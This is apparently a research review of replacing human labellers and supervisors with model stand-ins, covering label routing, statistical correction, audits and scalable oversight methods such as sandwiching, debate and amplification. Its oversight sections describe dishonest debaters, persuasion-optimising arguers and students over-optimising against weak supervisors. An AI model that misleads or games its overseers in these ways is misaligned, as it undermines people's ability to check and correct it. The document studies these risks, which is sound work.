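A second opinion can reveal mistakes that a model makes confidently. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose which preferences people should label when the number of human labels is limited. In place of people, it used personas, which are invented users with written profiles and synthetic preferences between pairs of answers. A model with 4 billion parameters predicted every preference, and each selection rule could pick 20% of the predictions to replace with the persona's own choice.

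Choosing the pairs on which the small model was least certain barely helped the worst-served tenth of personas. On four datasets, their label quality (100% means perfect labels) ranged from 0.04 points lower to 0.6 points higher than with random choice. Choosing pairs on which three larger models disagreed with one another raised label quality by 0.9 to 2.0 points over random choice.

The best rule compared the small model with the larger ones. If the small model gives answer A a probability *p* of being preferred, and the larger models give it μ on average, the expected squared error is

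s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

The small model is most uncertain at p = 0.5, where s is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. If it is confident in A (p = 0.95) and the others favour B (μ = 0.2), s is 0.72. The rule therefore sends people confident predictions that conflict with the other models' predictions before it sends them uncertain ones. With equal weight on every persona, this rule beat random choice by 4.8 to 5.7 points for the worst-served tenth.

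Part of this gain probably comes from the larger models being better judges. If so, a team could have used them as the labellers. Errors are also correlated across models, even those from different developers, so the second model may miss a fraud that the stand-in misses.

*CropReward* (2026) is a collection of 106,995 preferences between ways of cropping a photograph. Five models vote on each pair, and their votes determine only how many people judge it. Two people judge a pair if the models are unanimous, four if the models disagree but the leading answer is at least two votes ahead of the next, and six if the vote is closer. People give every final label without seeing the votes, so at least two people have a chance to catch a mistake that all five models make. The drawback is that every pair needs at least two human judgements.

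In *DALL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a text-labelling system whose users write simple labelling rules. The system flags items for review when a model has low confidence and the rules conflict.

#### Finding labels that don't fit

Xu and colleagues look for disagreement between a model's labels and a second model trained on those same labels. The procedure in Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), *RLTHF*, runs as follows:

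1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices, then scores the same pairs.
3. The system ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
4. At the very bottom, where the reward model firmly disagrees, the system reverses the label. People label a batch of the pairs just above.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times for emphasis, and on the model labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 3.

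Human labels for 6% of a public set of assistant conversations raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels for 7% of a set of summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Chat models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained on all the human labels. Their win rates over the starting model were 58.1% compared with 55.7% for conversations, and 62.3% compared with 60.2% for summaries. The same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less.

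How the system used the human labels mattered as much as their number. Without the repetition and the removal of doubtful model labels, five rounds of human labelling left accuracy at about 76% on both datasets. A few thousand corrections have little effect when mixed into a much larger set that still contains the errors.

The method finds labels that conflict with the main patterns in GPT-4o's choices, so it can miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always preferred the more flattering answer, the reward model would learn the same preference and rank those labels among the safest. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the safest-looking labels, less than 0.1% of the data, to catch a broad misunderstanding of the task. A sample that small would probably miss a bias that affects only a rare kind of conversation.

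Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, also send each item either to people or to a model, but they base the split on the expected result for the whole dataset. They train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and model labels, then search for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures performed better than those trained on labels from either source alone. However, the method predicts average performance, so neglecting a rare kind of prompt would barely lower a mixture's predicted score.

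### Correcting an average

Sometimes a team needs a number rather than a set of labels, such as the share of last month's conversations that were harmful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* how to get a trustworthy estimate from an untrustworthy model. The estimate is the average of the model's labels over all the items, plus the average difference between the human label and the model's label on a random sample:

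estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is the model's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and y is the human label. The first sum covers all N items and the second covers the n items that people labelled.

Suppose the stand-in flags 2.0% of a million conversations. People label a random sample of 1,000 from the full million and find 26 harmful. The stand-in flagged 20 of the same 1,000, because it missed eight harmful ones and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. It undercounted by 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is 2.0% + 0.6% = 2.6%.

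The correction removes the bias whatever mistakes the model makes. If the model misses every instance of a type of fraud, the first average is too low by that fraud's share of the traffic, and the second is too high by the same amount, apart from sampling error. This requires a random sample that was not used to train the model.

In this example, the 1,000 human labels alone would also give 2.6%, but using the stand-in makes the estimate more precise. The margin of error falls from about 1.0 percentage point to about 0.6, because the stand-in's label differs from the human label on only 10 of the 1,000 items, so the difference between them varies less than the human label itself. Reaching the same precision without the stand-in would require about 2,500 human labels.

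#### Why the individual labels stay wrong

The eight misses in the sample suggest that the stand-in missed about 8,000 harmful conversations in the full million. People have identified only eight of them, and the correction doesn't identify the others. A classifier trained on the million labels would still learn from all of those wrong labels.

A team can instead apply the correction to the training objective, which is itself an average. Chen and colleagues did this, using a small human sample to estimate how many errors a candidate classifier makes. Ding and colleagues also tried it on their personas. Average performance stayed about the same, and performance for the worst-served tenth improved. The human sample still has to include the cases that matter, because if it contains no instance of the fraud, the estimated correction for that fraud is zero.

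#### Choosing the sample actively

A purely random sample spends most of its labels on conversations that the stand-in gets right. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) choose items with unequal probabilities and adjust for it afterwards:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where πᵢ is the probability of sending item i to a person, and ξᵢ is 1 if the item is sent and 0 if not. An item with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, since it represents nine others like it that nobody checked. The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on such items. In practice, the model's uncertainty has to serve as a guide to that.

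Confident mistakes do less harm here than in routing, where a confidence threshold gives confidently mislabelled items no chance of reaching a person. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 instances of a new fraud, the stand-in confidently labels them all harmless, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection. There is a 37% chance that people see none of them, which makes the estimate too low by 0.1 percentage points. If they see one, it counts a thousand times and the estimate is right. If they see two, the estimate is too high by 0.1 points. The estimate is noisy but right on average, as long as every item has some chance of selection. Mixing in some uniform random sampling keeps the probabilities from getting too small.

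In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of estimate to two types of human work, full labels and judgements about which of two model outputs is better. Their method learns how to divide a fixed budget between labels and judgements.

### Auditing the stand-in

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of how well a model's labels agree with those of human annotators, which a team can run before using the model in their place. At least three people label the same sample of perhaps 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model's labels and that person's labels match those of the remaining people. The model wins against that person if it matches the others about as well, after an allowance for being cheaper and faster. It passes if it wins against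 at least half of the people.

This is a better standard than a fixed agreement rate because it accounts for how much the annotators disagree with each other. But a model can meet it on such a small sample and still mislabel every instance of a rare type of fraud. It can also meet it by making the same mistakes as the annotators.

#### How many checks a rare case needs

Suppose people check 300 of the stand-in's labels on hateful threats and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.01. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate on threats is below about 1%. In general, zero errors in *n* checks give a limit of about 3/n. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

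Finding 300 threats takes much longer than reading them. If threats make up 1% of traffic, people have to read about 30,000 random conversations. At a minute each, that takes 500 hours, compared with five hours for the 300 threats alone. The categories that Markov and colleagues measured at OpenAI were much rarer. Self-harm made up 0.04% of prompts, so finding 300 examples would take about 750,000 checks. Hateful threats made up 0.017%, so finding 300 would take about 1.8 million.

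Checking 300 random conversations and finding no errors also gives an upper limit of 1%, but on the error rate across all traffic. If threats are 1% of traffic, the stand-in could still mislabel nearly all of them.

Checking only the conversations that the stand-in flags as threats shows how many of its alarms are false, but not how many threats it missed. The experiments in *LAUD* on sorting product names suggest that two oracles can look nearly equal on a check of positive labels, yet produce classifiers that find very different numbers of products. When a person answered the learner's questions, 98% of the products that the classifier labelled as coffee were coffee, according to the oracle's check of a sample. With a language model as the oracle, the figure was 95%. But the first classifier found 4,249 coffee products among 100,000, and the second found only 2,535. For tea, the precision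 was again similar (95% and 93%), but the second classifier found almost twice as many products as the first.

Searching by keyword or by another model's score finds missed threats with less effort than reading at random, but the 1% limit then covers only the kinds of threat that the search can find. Annotators can also write test cases themselves, but these will include only the threats they can think of.

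Random checks remain useful for novel cases because they do not rely on a model to recognise what is unusual. If a new fraud makes up one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one instance, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The person reading the conversation must then recognise it as fraud. One instance is too few to estimate an error rate but enough to start a targeted search.

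### An industrial example

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how people and models shared the labelling of training data for reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. In the first stage, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which then guided the automatic selection and labelling of tens of millions more. The human-verified pairs made up only a few per cent of the final data.

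Adding 12 million pairs to the initial data without this curation barely improved performance. With curation, performance rose steadily, and the largest gains came in the automatic stage. The human labels therefore seem to have been valuable mainly because they made the automatic labels usable. However, these results measure only overall performance and do not show how the automatic stage handled kinds of question that the annotators seldom saw.

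### When no single label is correct

The methods in this section compare the stand-in's label with a single human label, but careful people may label the same message differently. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotation errors from human label variation, meaning plausible differences that come from subjectivity or ambiguity. Conflicting labels can contain both. One way to tell them apart is to have annotators explain their labels and then judge, in a second round, which explanations are valid.

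Active learning should account for items on which careful readers disagree. Suppose six in ten find a joke threatening and four do not. A good classifier should score it near 0.6, but uncertainty sampling would select it for another label because that score is close to 0.5. The learner could use much of its labelling budget on items that will stay uncertain however many labels they receive. Gruber and colleagues suggest recording a distribution of labels, such as 60% harmful and 40% harmless, and adding a step to the loop that chooses which annotator to ask.

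Disagreement among annotators also affects the other methods. In learning to defer, the person's chance of being "right" has no clear meaning if there is no right answer. The corrected average still works, but with one randomly chosen annotator per item it estimates how often an annotator would call a conversation harmful. An audit of 300 ambiguous items will almost never find zero errors, because another annotator would dispute many of the labels however good the stand-in was. The alternative annotator test is less affected because it compares the model with several people and does not need a true label.

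*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preferences between chatbot answers typically have no true label, which makes it hard to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes. The choice of whom to ask then affects whose preferences the trained model will follow. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight on a designated tenth of their personas, that group received more than a third of the human labels. Its label quality rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but label quality fell for the worst-served tenth and on average over all personas.

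## Simulated people in research on scalable oversight

Most of the methods for dividing labels assume that a careful person with enough time would label nearly every item correctly. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose output people cannot fully check, also deals with tasks where that assumption fails. To test a supervision method on such tasks, researchers need a supervisor who doesn't know the right answers, but they also need a way to find those answers. They often use a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

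### Too many outputs, or outputs too hard to judge

The term "scalable oversight" covers two different problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that someone has dropped. Any owner can tell the two apart but doesn't want to answer a question about every object on the floor. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) studies a similar shortage of time, which arises when a model's outputs are so large that people need a long time to read them and give reliable feedback.

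The other problem is that people may judge an output wrongly even with plenty of time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) are concerned with this problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, where they discuss supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Ye and Benton, who use a frontier model to simulate a scarce expert, distinguish the two problems and address only the shortage of time.

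Suppose a company's AI agents submit 10,000 changes to its software each week, and its reviewers have a total of 400 hours to check them. They could spend 2.4 minutes on every change, or two hours on each of 200 changes. If two hours are enough to find any dangerous flaw, the company has only a problem of quantity. If its reviewers would miss some flaws however long they looked, it also has a problem of difficulty.

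The budget partly determines which problem a team faces. A reviewer who would find a flaw in two hours may well miss it in 2.4 minutes, so a team that gives its reviewers too little time per item collects unreliable labels on a task that people can do with enough time.

### What a stand-in adds to each

A learned stand-in can help with quantity for the following reasons:

1. The reviewers spend two hours on each of 200 changes, and by assumption their verdicts are right.
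2. The stand-in trains on these verdicts and predicts what the reviewers would have concluded about the other 9,800.
3. Since the reviewers would have been right, the stand-in is wrong only where it mispredicts them.
4. The reviewers can measure how often that happens by checking a random sample of its verdicts.

If the stand-in disagrees with careful reviewers on 3% of changes, it is wrong on 3%. More labels can lower its error rate, and the methods in the previous section can direct reviewers to the changes where the stand-in is least reliable. The usual difficulties with rare and novel flaws remain, but a person who looks at such a flaw for two hours will recognise it.

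Suppose that careful reviewers are wrong on 10% of changes. A perfect copy would also be wrong on 10%, and a stand-in that disagrees with them on 3% could be wrong on as many as 13%. The check in step 4 would not reveal the reviewers' errors, because they would repeat them when checking the stand-in. In a random sample of 300 changes, they would disagree with it about nine times, whether their own error rate was zero or 10%.

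A model trained on human labels can be more accurate than the people who gave them. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation showed this for models trained on labels from weaker models. But such a model can improve on people's answers only where its own answers differ, so the more faithfully it simulates people, the fewer of their errors it can correct. Checking whether the differences are improvements also requires correct answers from another source.

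A stand-in alone therefore does not solve the problem of difficulty. The main proposed solutions give the judge assistance, which may turn a question that people answer badly into questions they answer well.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to test such assistance while correct answers are still available. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or anything the experts have written. The experts then judge how well the ordinary people did.

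In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model was trained on much medical research, but also on outdated findings and uninformed social media posts. The participants might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay consistent. Clinicians would then show them how often this method had misled them.

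Bowman and colleagues describe the research as having an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the participants work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well. In the outer loop, the experts evaluate the result, and the researchers improve the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can rely on it for tasks no expert can check.

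Bowman and colleagues simplified this design for their own experiment. Their participants could talk to a language-model assistant but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two public datasets, MMLU and QuALITY, replaced the experts. MMLU contains exam questions at school, university and professional level. QuALITY contains questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

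With the assistant's help, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The assistant often made mistakes, so participants must have recognised many of them.

The participants were real people, but only five answered 100 questions for each task, and the results leave out one person from each group. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% without help, while the other four scored 57%. On the stories, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants also beat the model's best result, so they were not the ordinary people that the design requires.

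The exclusions fit the purpose of the experiment, but the results depend on who counts as a typical person. With the fifth participant included, the average unaided score on the stories would have been 57% instead of 49%. A researcher who replaces the participants with a model makes the same choice when picking the model, usually with less information about whom it resembles.

### Breaking a question into parts

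Amplification is a form of assistance in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and a model answers those. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave a learned model of the human a central part in it. Four processes run side by side:

1. A person receives a question, asks the learner a series of sub-questions and combines its answers.
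2. A second model trains to predict which sub-questions the person asks and how the person combines the answers.
3. This model of the person, together with the learner, answers many more questions in the same way.
4. The learner trains to give these answers directly, without going through the sub-questions.

One of the tasks resembles tracking a card through repeated shuffles. A table shows where one shuffle moves the card from each of 64 positions, and the question is where a card ends up after, for example, 64 identical shuffles. This can be answered by finding where the card is after 32 shuffles, then where another 32 take it from there. At first the learner can only look up single shuffles. That lets it help answer questions about two shuffles, then four, and so on, reaching 64 after six doublings.

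The assistance here is decomposition, which makes the hard question answerable. The model of the person only repeats easy decisions, many more times than a person could. This fits the argument above, since the model can handle that quantity because people get each decision right.

Small errors can still add up. If an answer depends on 64 decisions and each is right 99% of the time, all 64 are right only 53% of the time. A team would have to measure the stand-in's error rate on single decisions very precisely to know whether to trust the final answers.

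The experiments used five algorithmic tasks and no human participants. A program supplied the decompositions, and the learner solved the tasks without being given correct answers to the hard questions. The results show that the training scheme can work if somebody knows how to split the questions. The experiments didn't test whether people could split a question such as whether a research plan is sound, whose parts are far less clear.

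### Human and model judges of debates

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Debate is meant to let the judge recognise a mistake they couldn't have found themselves, once an opponent points it out. Bowman and colleagues consider debate well suited to sandwiching because it gives one side a reason to mislead, which makes even a usually helpful model a realistic test of the judge.

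*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used both human and model judges. The debaters could read a story and quote from it, but the judge had only the question, the two possible answers and the debate.

| Judge | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

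Debates raised the accuracy of both kinds of judge by 28 percentage points. A researcher with only the model judges would have estimated this benefit correctly but underestimated the final accuracy by 12 points. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. This made the judges more accurate, apparently because it was easier to argue persuasively for the true answer.

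*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered more kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, and used weaker models in place of human judges. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also improved on a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

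Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient substitute for a real gap in expertise, but an imperfect one. A quotation can settle a dispute about the story, and the judge needs no special skill to understand it. In mathematics, the judge may be unable to follow the decisive step even when a debater points to it. A dishonest debater may also give a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Kenton and colleagues had no human judges, so their mixed results could reflect a weakness of debate or of the models that stood in for people.

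Lang, Huang and Li's later debate experiment, described above, leaves the same question open, because models filled every role in it too.

Later work also suggests that the 2024 figures for model judges are out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on language models with 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44% of the findings have expired and another 34% have weakened. For example, model judges' preference for longer answers has faded, while their preference for their own output has grown stronger. A simulated judge built from a newer model may therefore have different faults from the one in the original experiment, while people's faults have presumably changed much less.

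Debate and decomposition also rely on the assistant. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem with this kind of work. People need a trustworthy assistant to check a powerful system, but if the assistant is equally powerful, they first need a way to check the assistant. Debate partly addresses this problem because neither debater has to be honest all the time as long as each has a reason to expose the other's dishonesty, though it works only on questions where dishonesty can be exposed.

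### Small models and hurried people as weak supervisors

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision in two ways, so readers can compare a program's weaknesses with those of people. They first had small language models supervise larger ones on mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions. They then repeated the experiment with human supervisors who had very little time.

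As is usual for chat models, the larger model first imitated the supervisor's demonstrations, then learned from the supervisor's choices between pairs of answers. After the imitation stage, it did better than its supervisor in every setting, though far worse than a copy trained on correct demonstrations.

The second stage added little or nothing, and sometimes did harm. It used DPO, a method that shifts a model directly towards the answers the supervisor preferred, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. A weak penalty gave the best results when a perfect judge made the choices, but led to over-optimisation when a small model made them. A strong penalty prevented over-optimisation, but also kept the student close to its starting point, including the errors it had learned from the demonstrations.

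Ye and colleagues proposed using the same choices to repair the demonstrations instead:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between each new answer and the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answers that lost, up to a fixed share of the data per round (15% in the simulations).
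5. Train a fresh model from the original pretrained one on the revised data, and repeat.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in answers it has trained on. Starting afresh in step 5 allows large changes without prolonged optimization that exploits the supervisor's weaknesses. This method, called iterative label refinement, beat DPO in all four simulated settings.

Ye and colleagues reason that even a poor supervisor improves the data as long as it picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. For example, if exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 questions, and the old answer is right on 50 of them, a supervisor that chooses correctly 60% of the time raises the number of right answers from 50 to 60. But if the old answer is right on 70, the same supervisor lowers the number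 from 70 to 60. When the researchers replaced answers without consulting a supervisor, performance fell.

#### Where the people agreed with the simulation

For the human version, online workers wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions, with one to two minutes for each. Workers also made 1,000 choices for each method in each of two rounds, at 30 seconds to a minute per choice. The student was a 70-billion-parameter model.

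The main result carried over, with label refinement improving the student faster and more consistently than DPO. With a weak penalty, DPO rose quickly and then levelled off. The students also surpassed some of their human teachers. For example, one worker had explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a wood missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with the student's correct explanation. In both rounds, for over 20% of questions, workers were at least moderately confident that the student's answer was better than the human one.

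The people wrote poor demonstrations, as the researchers had intended, but their choices between answers led to results most like those of the simulation with reliable choices. Even in under a minute, most workers could apparently tell which of two answers to an everyday instruction was better. The small models had been bad at both writing and judging, so they misrepresented how well these people could judge.

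The agreement is therefore good evidence for the ranking of the two methods and weaker evidence for the explanation. It also doesn't settle the harder case of people who lack the knowledge to judge at all, because a time limit only makes people careless at something they can do. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest competition mathematics or difficult programming as a closer test. They also used only DPO, and preference training with a separate reward model might have worked better.

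### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

Anthropic would like AI systems to do some of its safety research, so it could use a model that judges research as experts do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how closely current models' judgments match those of experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

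Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion, so each case seemed clear to at least one expert.

To estimate how well people do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. The other models ranged from about 41% to the mid-50s, which guessing could produce.

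With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between models and experts is better established, and some of its causes are known. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

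Examples of the researchers' judgements helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that this is because they often looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked and applied that as a rule. A simulated researcher that learns such rules could predict a familiar panel fairly well and still be useless on a new kind of proposal.

A reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little reasoning. More effort did help Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

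Other tests of research judgement give better results. In *LigBench* (2026), a language model's choices agreed substantially with those of several PhD-level researchers on 100 pairs of research ideas. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiments from published papers with copies that each contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder version in both orders for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. People judged about 86% of a sample of the pairs to be valid, so even a perfect judge might not reach 100%.

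The same model was near chance on *TASTE*. *Tampered ML* may be easier to judge because its planted flaws give it an answer that does not depend on anyone's preferences. Even there, the models tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, open or conventional. Training a learner on such a judge's verdicts would reward it for writing proposals that look that way.

### What a simulated person leaves out

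People get tired as they work, as the radiologists in Mou and colleagues' example did over a single morning, whereas a model gives its five-thousandth judgment in the same state as its first. A researcher can make a simulated judge less accurate with each hour of simulated work, but has to get the rate of decline from real people. Short human studies don't provide that rate. The workers who compared answers for Ye and colleagues each saw 53 pairs, which would take less than an hour. Three of the pairs were attention checks, which the researchers used to filter out careless work.

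Susceptibility to persuasion is harder to add to a simulated person. In a proposal called market-making, which Bowman and colleagues describe as a relative of debate, one model learns to predict a person's opinion, and another produces whatever argument would change that prediction most. If confident-sounding statistics sway the predictor more than they sway people, the arguing model learns to produce them, and the experiment makes the method look worse than it is. If flattery works on people but not on the predictor, the experiment makes the method look safer than it is. Verdicts that people gave before anyone tried to persuade them contain little information about how people respond to either tactic.

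People also get better at a task as they do it. Participants in a sandwiching experiment can discover that an assistant contradicts itself when they rephrase a question, and then keep rephrasing questions to check its answers. A simulated participant trained only on answers from the first day won't reflect what people learn later. Researchers can retrain it during the experiment, but only if people are still doing some of the work.

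*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts disagree, rely on criteria they have never written down and revise their judgements over time. The researchers in *TASTE* did all three within a few hours. Their preferences matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time before the discussions, which is close to chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for preferences they held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

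A stand-in trained on either the first set of scores or all the revised scores would have learned mostly noise. To be useful, it would have to predict which opinions people keep after arguing with a colleague, and that information comes from the discussions, which are the expensive part of the procedure.

Whether these omissions matter depends on the experiment. For example, a simulation can leave out judges' fatigue in a study of how over-optimisation depends on the number of labels, but not in a study of whether people can supervise a system that argues with them all day.

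### Evidence or authority

If a stand-in could perfectly predict a panel's verdict, including the effects of tiredness and discussion, there might still be a reason to ask the panel, depending on what the verdict is for.

On one view, human feedback is evidence about a right answer. For example, a reviewer's opinion doesn't change whether a program has a security flaw. A predictor as accurate as the reviewer provides equally good evidence, and a more accurate one provides better evidence, so insisting on a human reviewer would mean accepting more flaws. The view also covers taste, because which of two stories a reader would enjoy more is a fact about the reader, and someone who knows the reader well can often report it correctly without asking.

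On the other view, some verdicts are decisions, and predicting a decision does not replace it. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. The person who decides can refuse, be held to account, and change course for a reason nobody foresaw. If a company asks people how much risk of injury a robot may take, it may want their permission as well as their estimate.

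*TASTE* contains both kinds of judgement in a single score. When Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions, they traced disagreements to these causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
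| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A better reader could correct the misreadings, and an experiment could in principle settle the expectations about facts, but no experiment would show how much novelty is worth relative to importance. Somebody has to choose those weights, and a stand-in trained on ten researchers' scores ends up with some mixture of their weights that nobody chose.

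Defenders of prediction can reply that people routinely delegate such choices. A research funder can set the weights once and let staff or a model apply them. The funder has still made the decision and can reverse it. Defenders can also point out that a reviewer who approves 10,000 changes at 2.4 minutes each has authority in name only. People may keep more control by making a few careful policy decisions, which a stand-in then applies, than by making many hurried ones.

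The reply is strongest for familiar cases, because people have already decided how to treat them. But if a new kind of sales message appears and careful people haven't yet considered whether it counts as fraud, the stand-in has no human decision to apply. It could try to predict what they would conclude after a discussion. That conclusion may depend on who takes part, what they read and how long they talk, so choosing which discussion to imagine is itself a policy decision.

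*Quick thoughts* suggests an arrangement that keeps a human veto: release a system only if unaided people and people with AI assistance both conclude that it is safe. If each process wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get through both. If they make the same mistakes, 10% still get through. The drawback is that either process can block a safe system. If each wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems, again independently, together they reject 19%. Someone who regards human feedback purely as evidence would keep the unaided judgement only if it caught enough mistakes to justify rejecting those additional safe systems, while someone who thinks the decision belongs to people would keep it even if it caught none.
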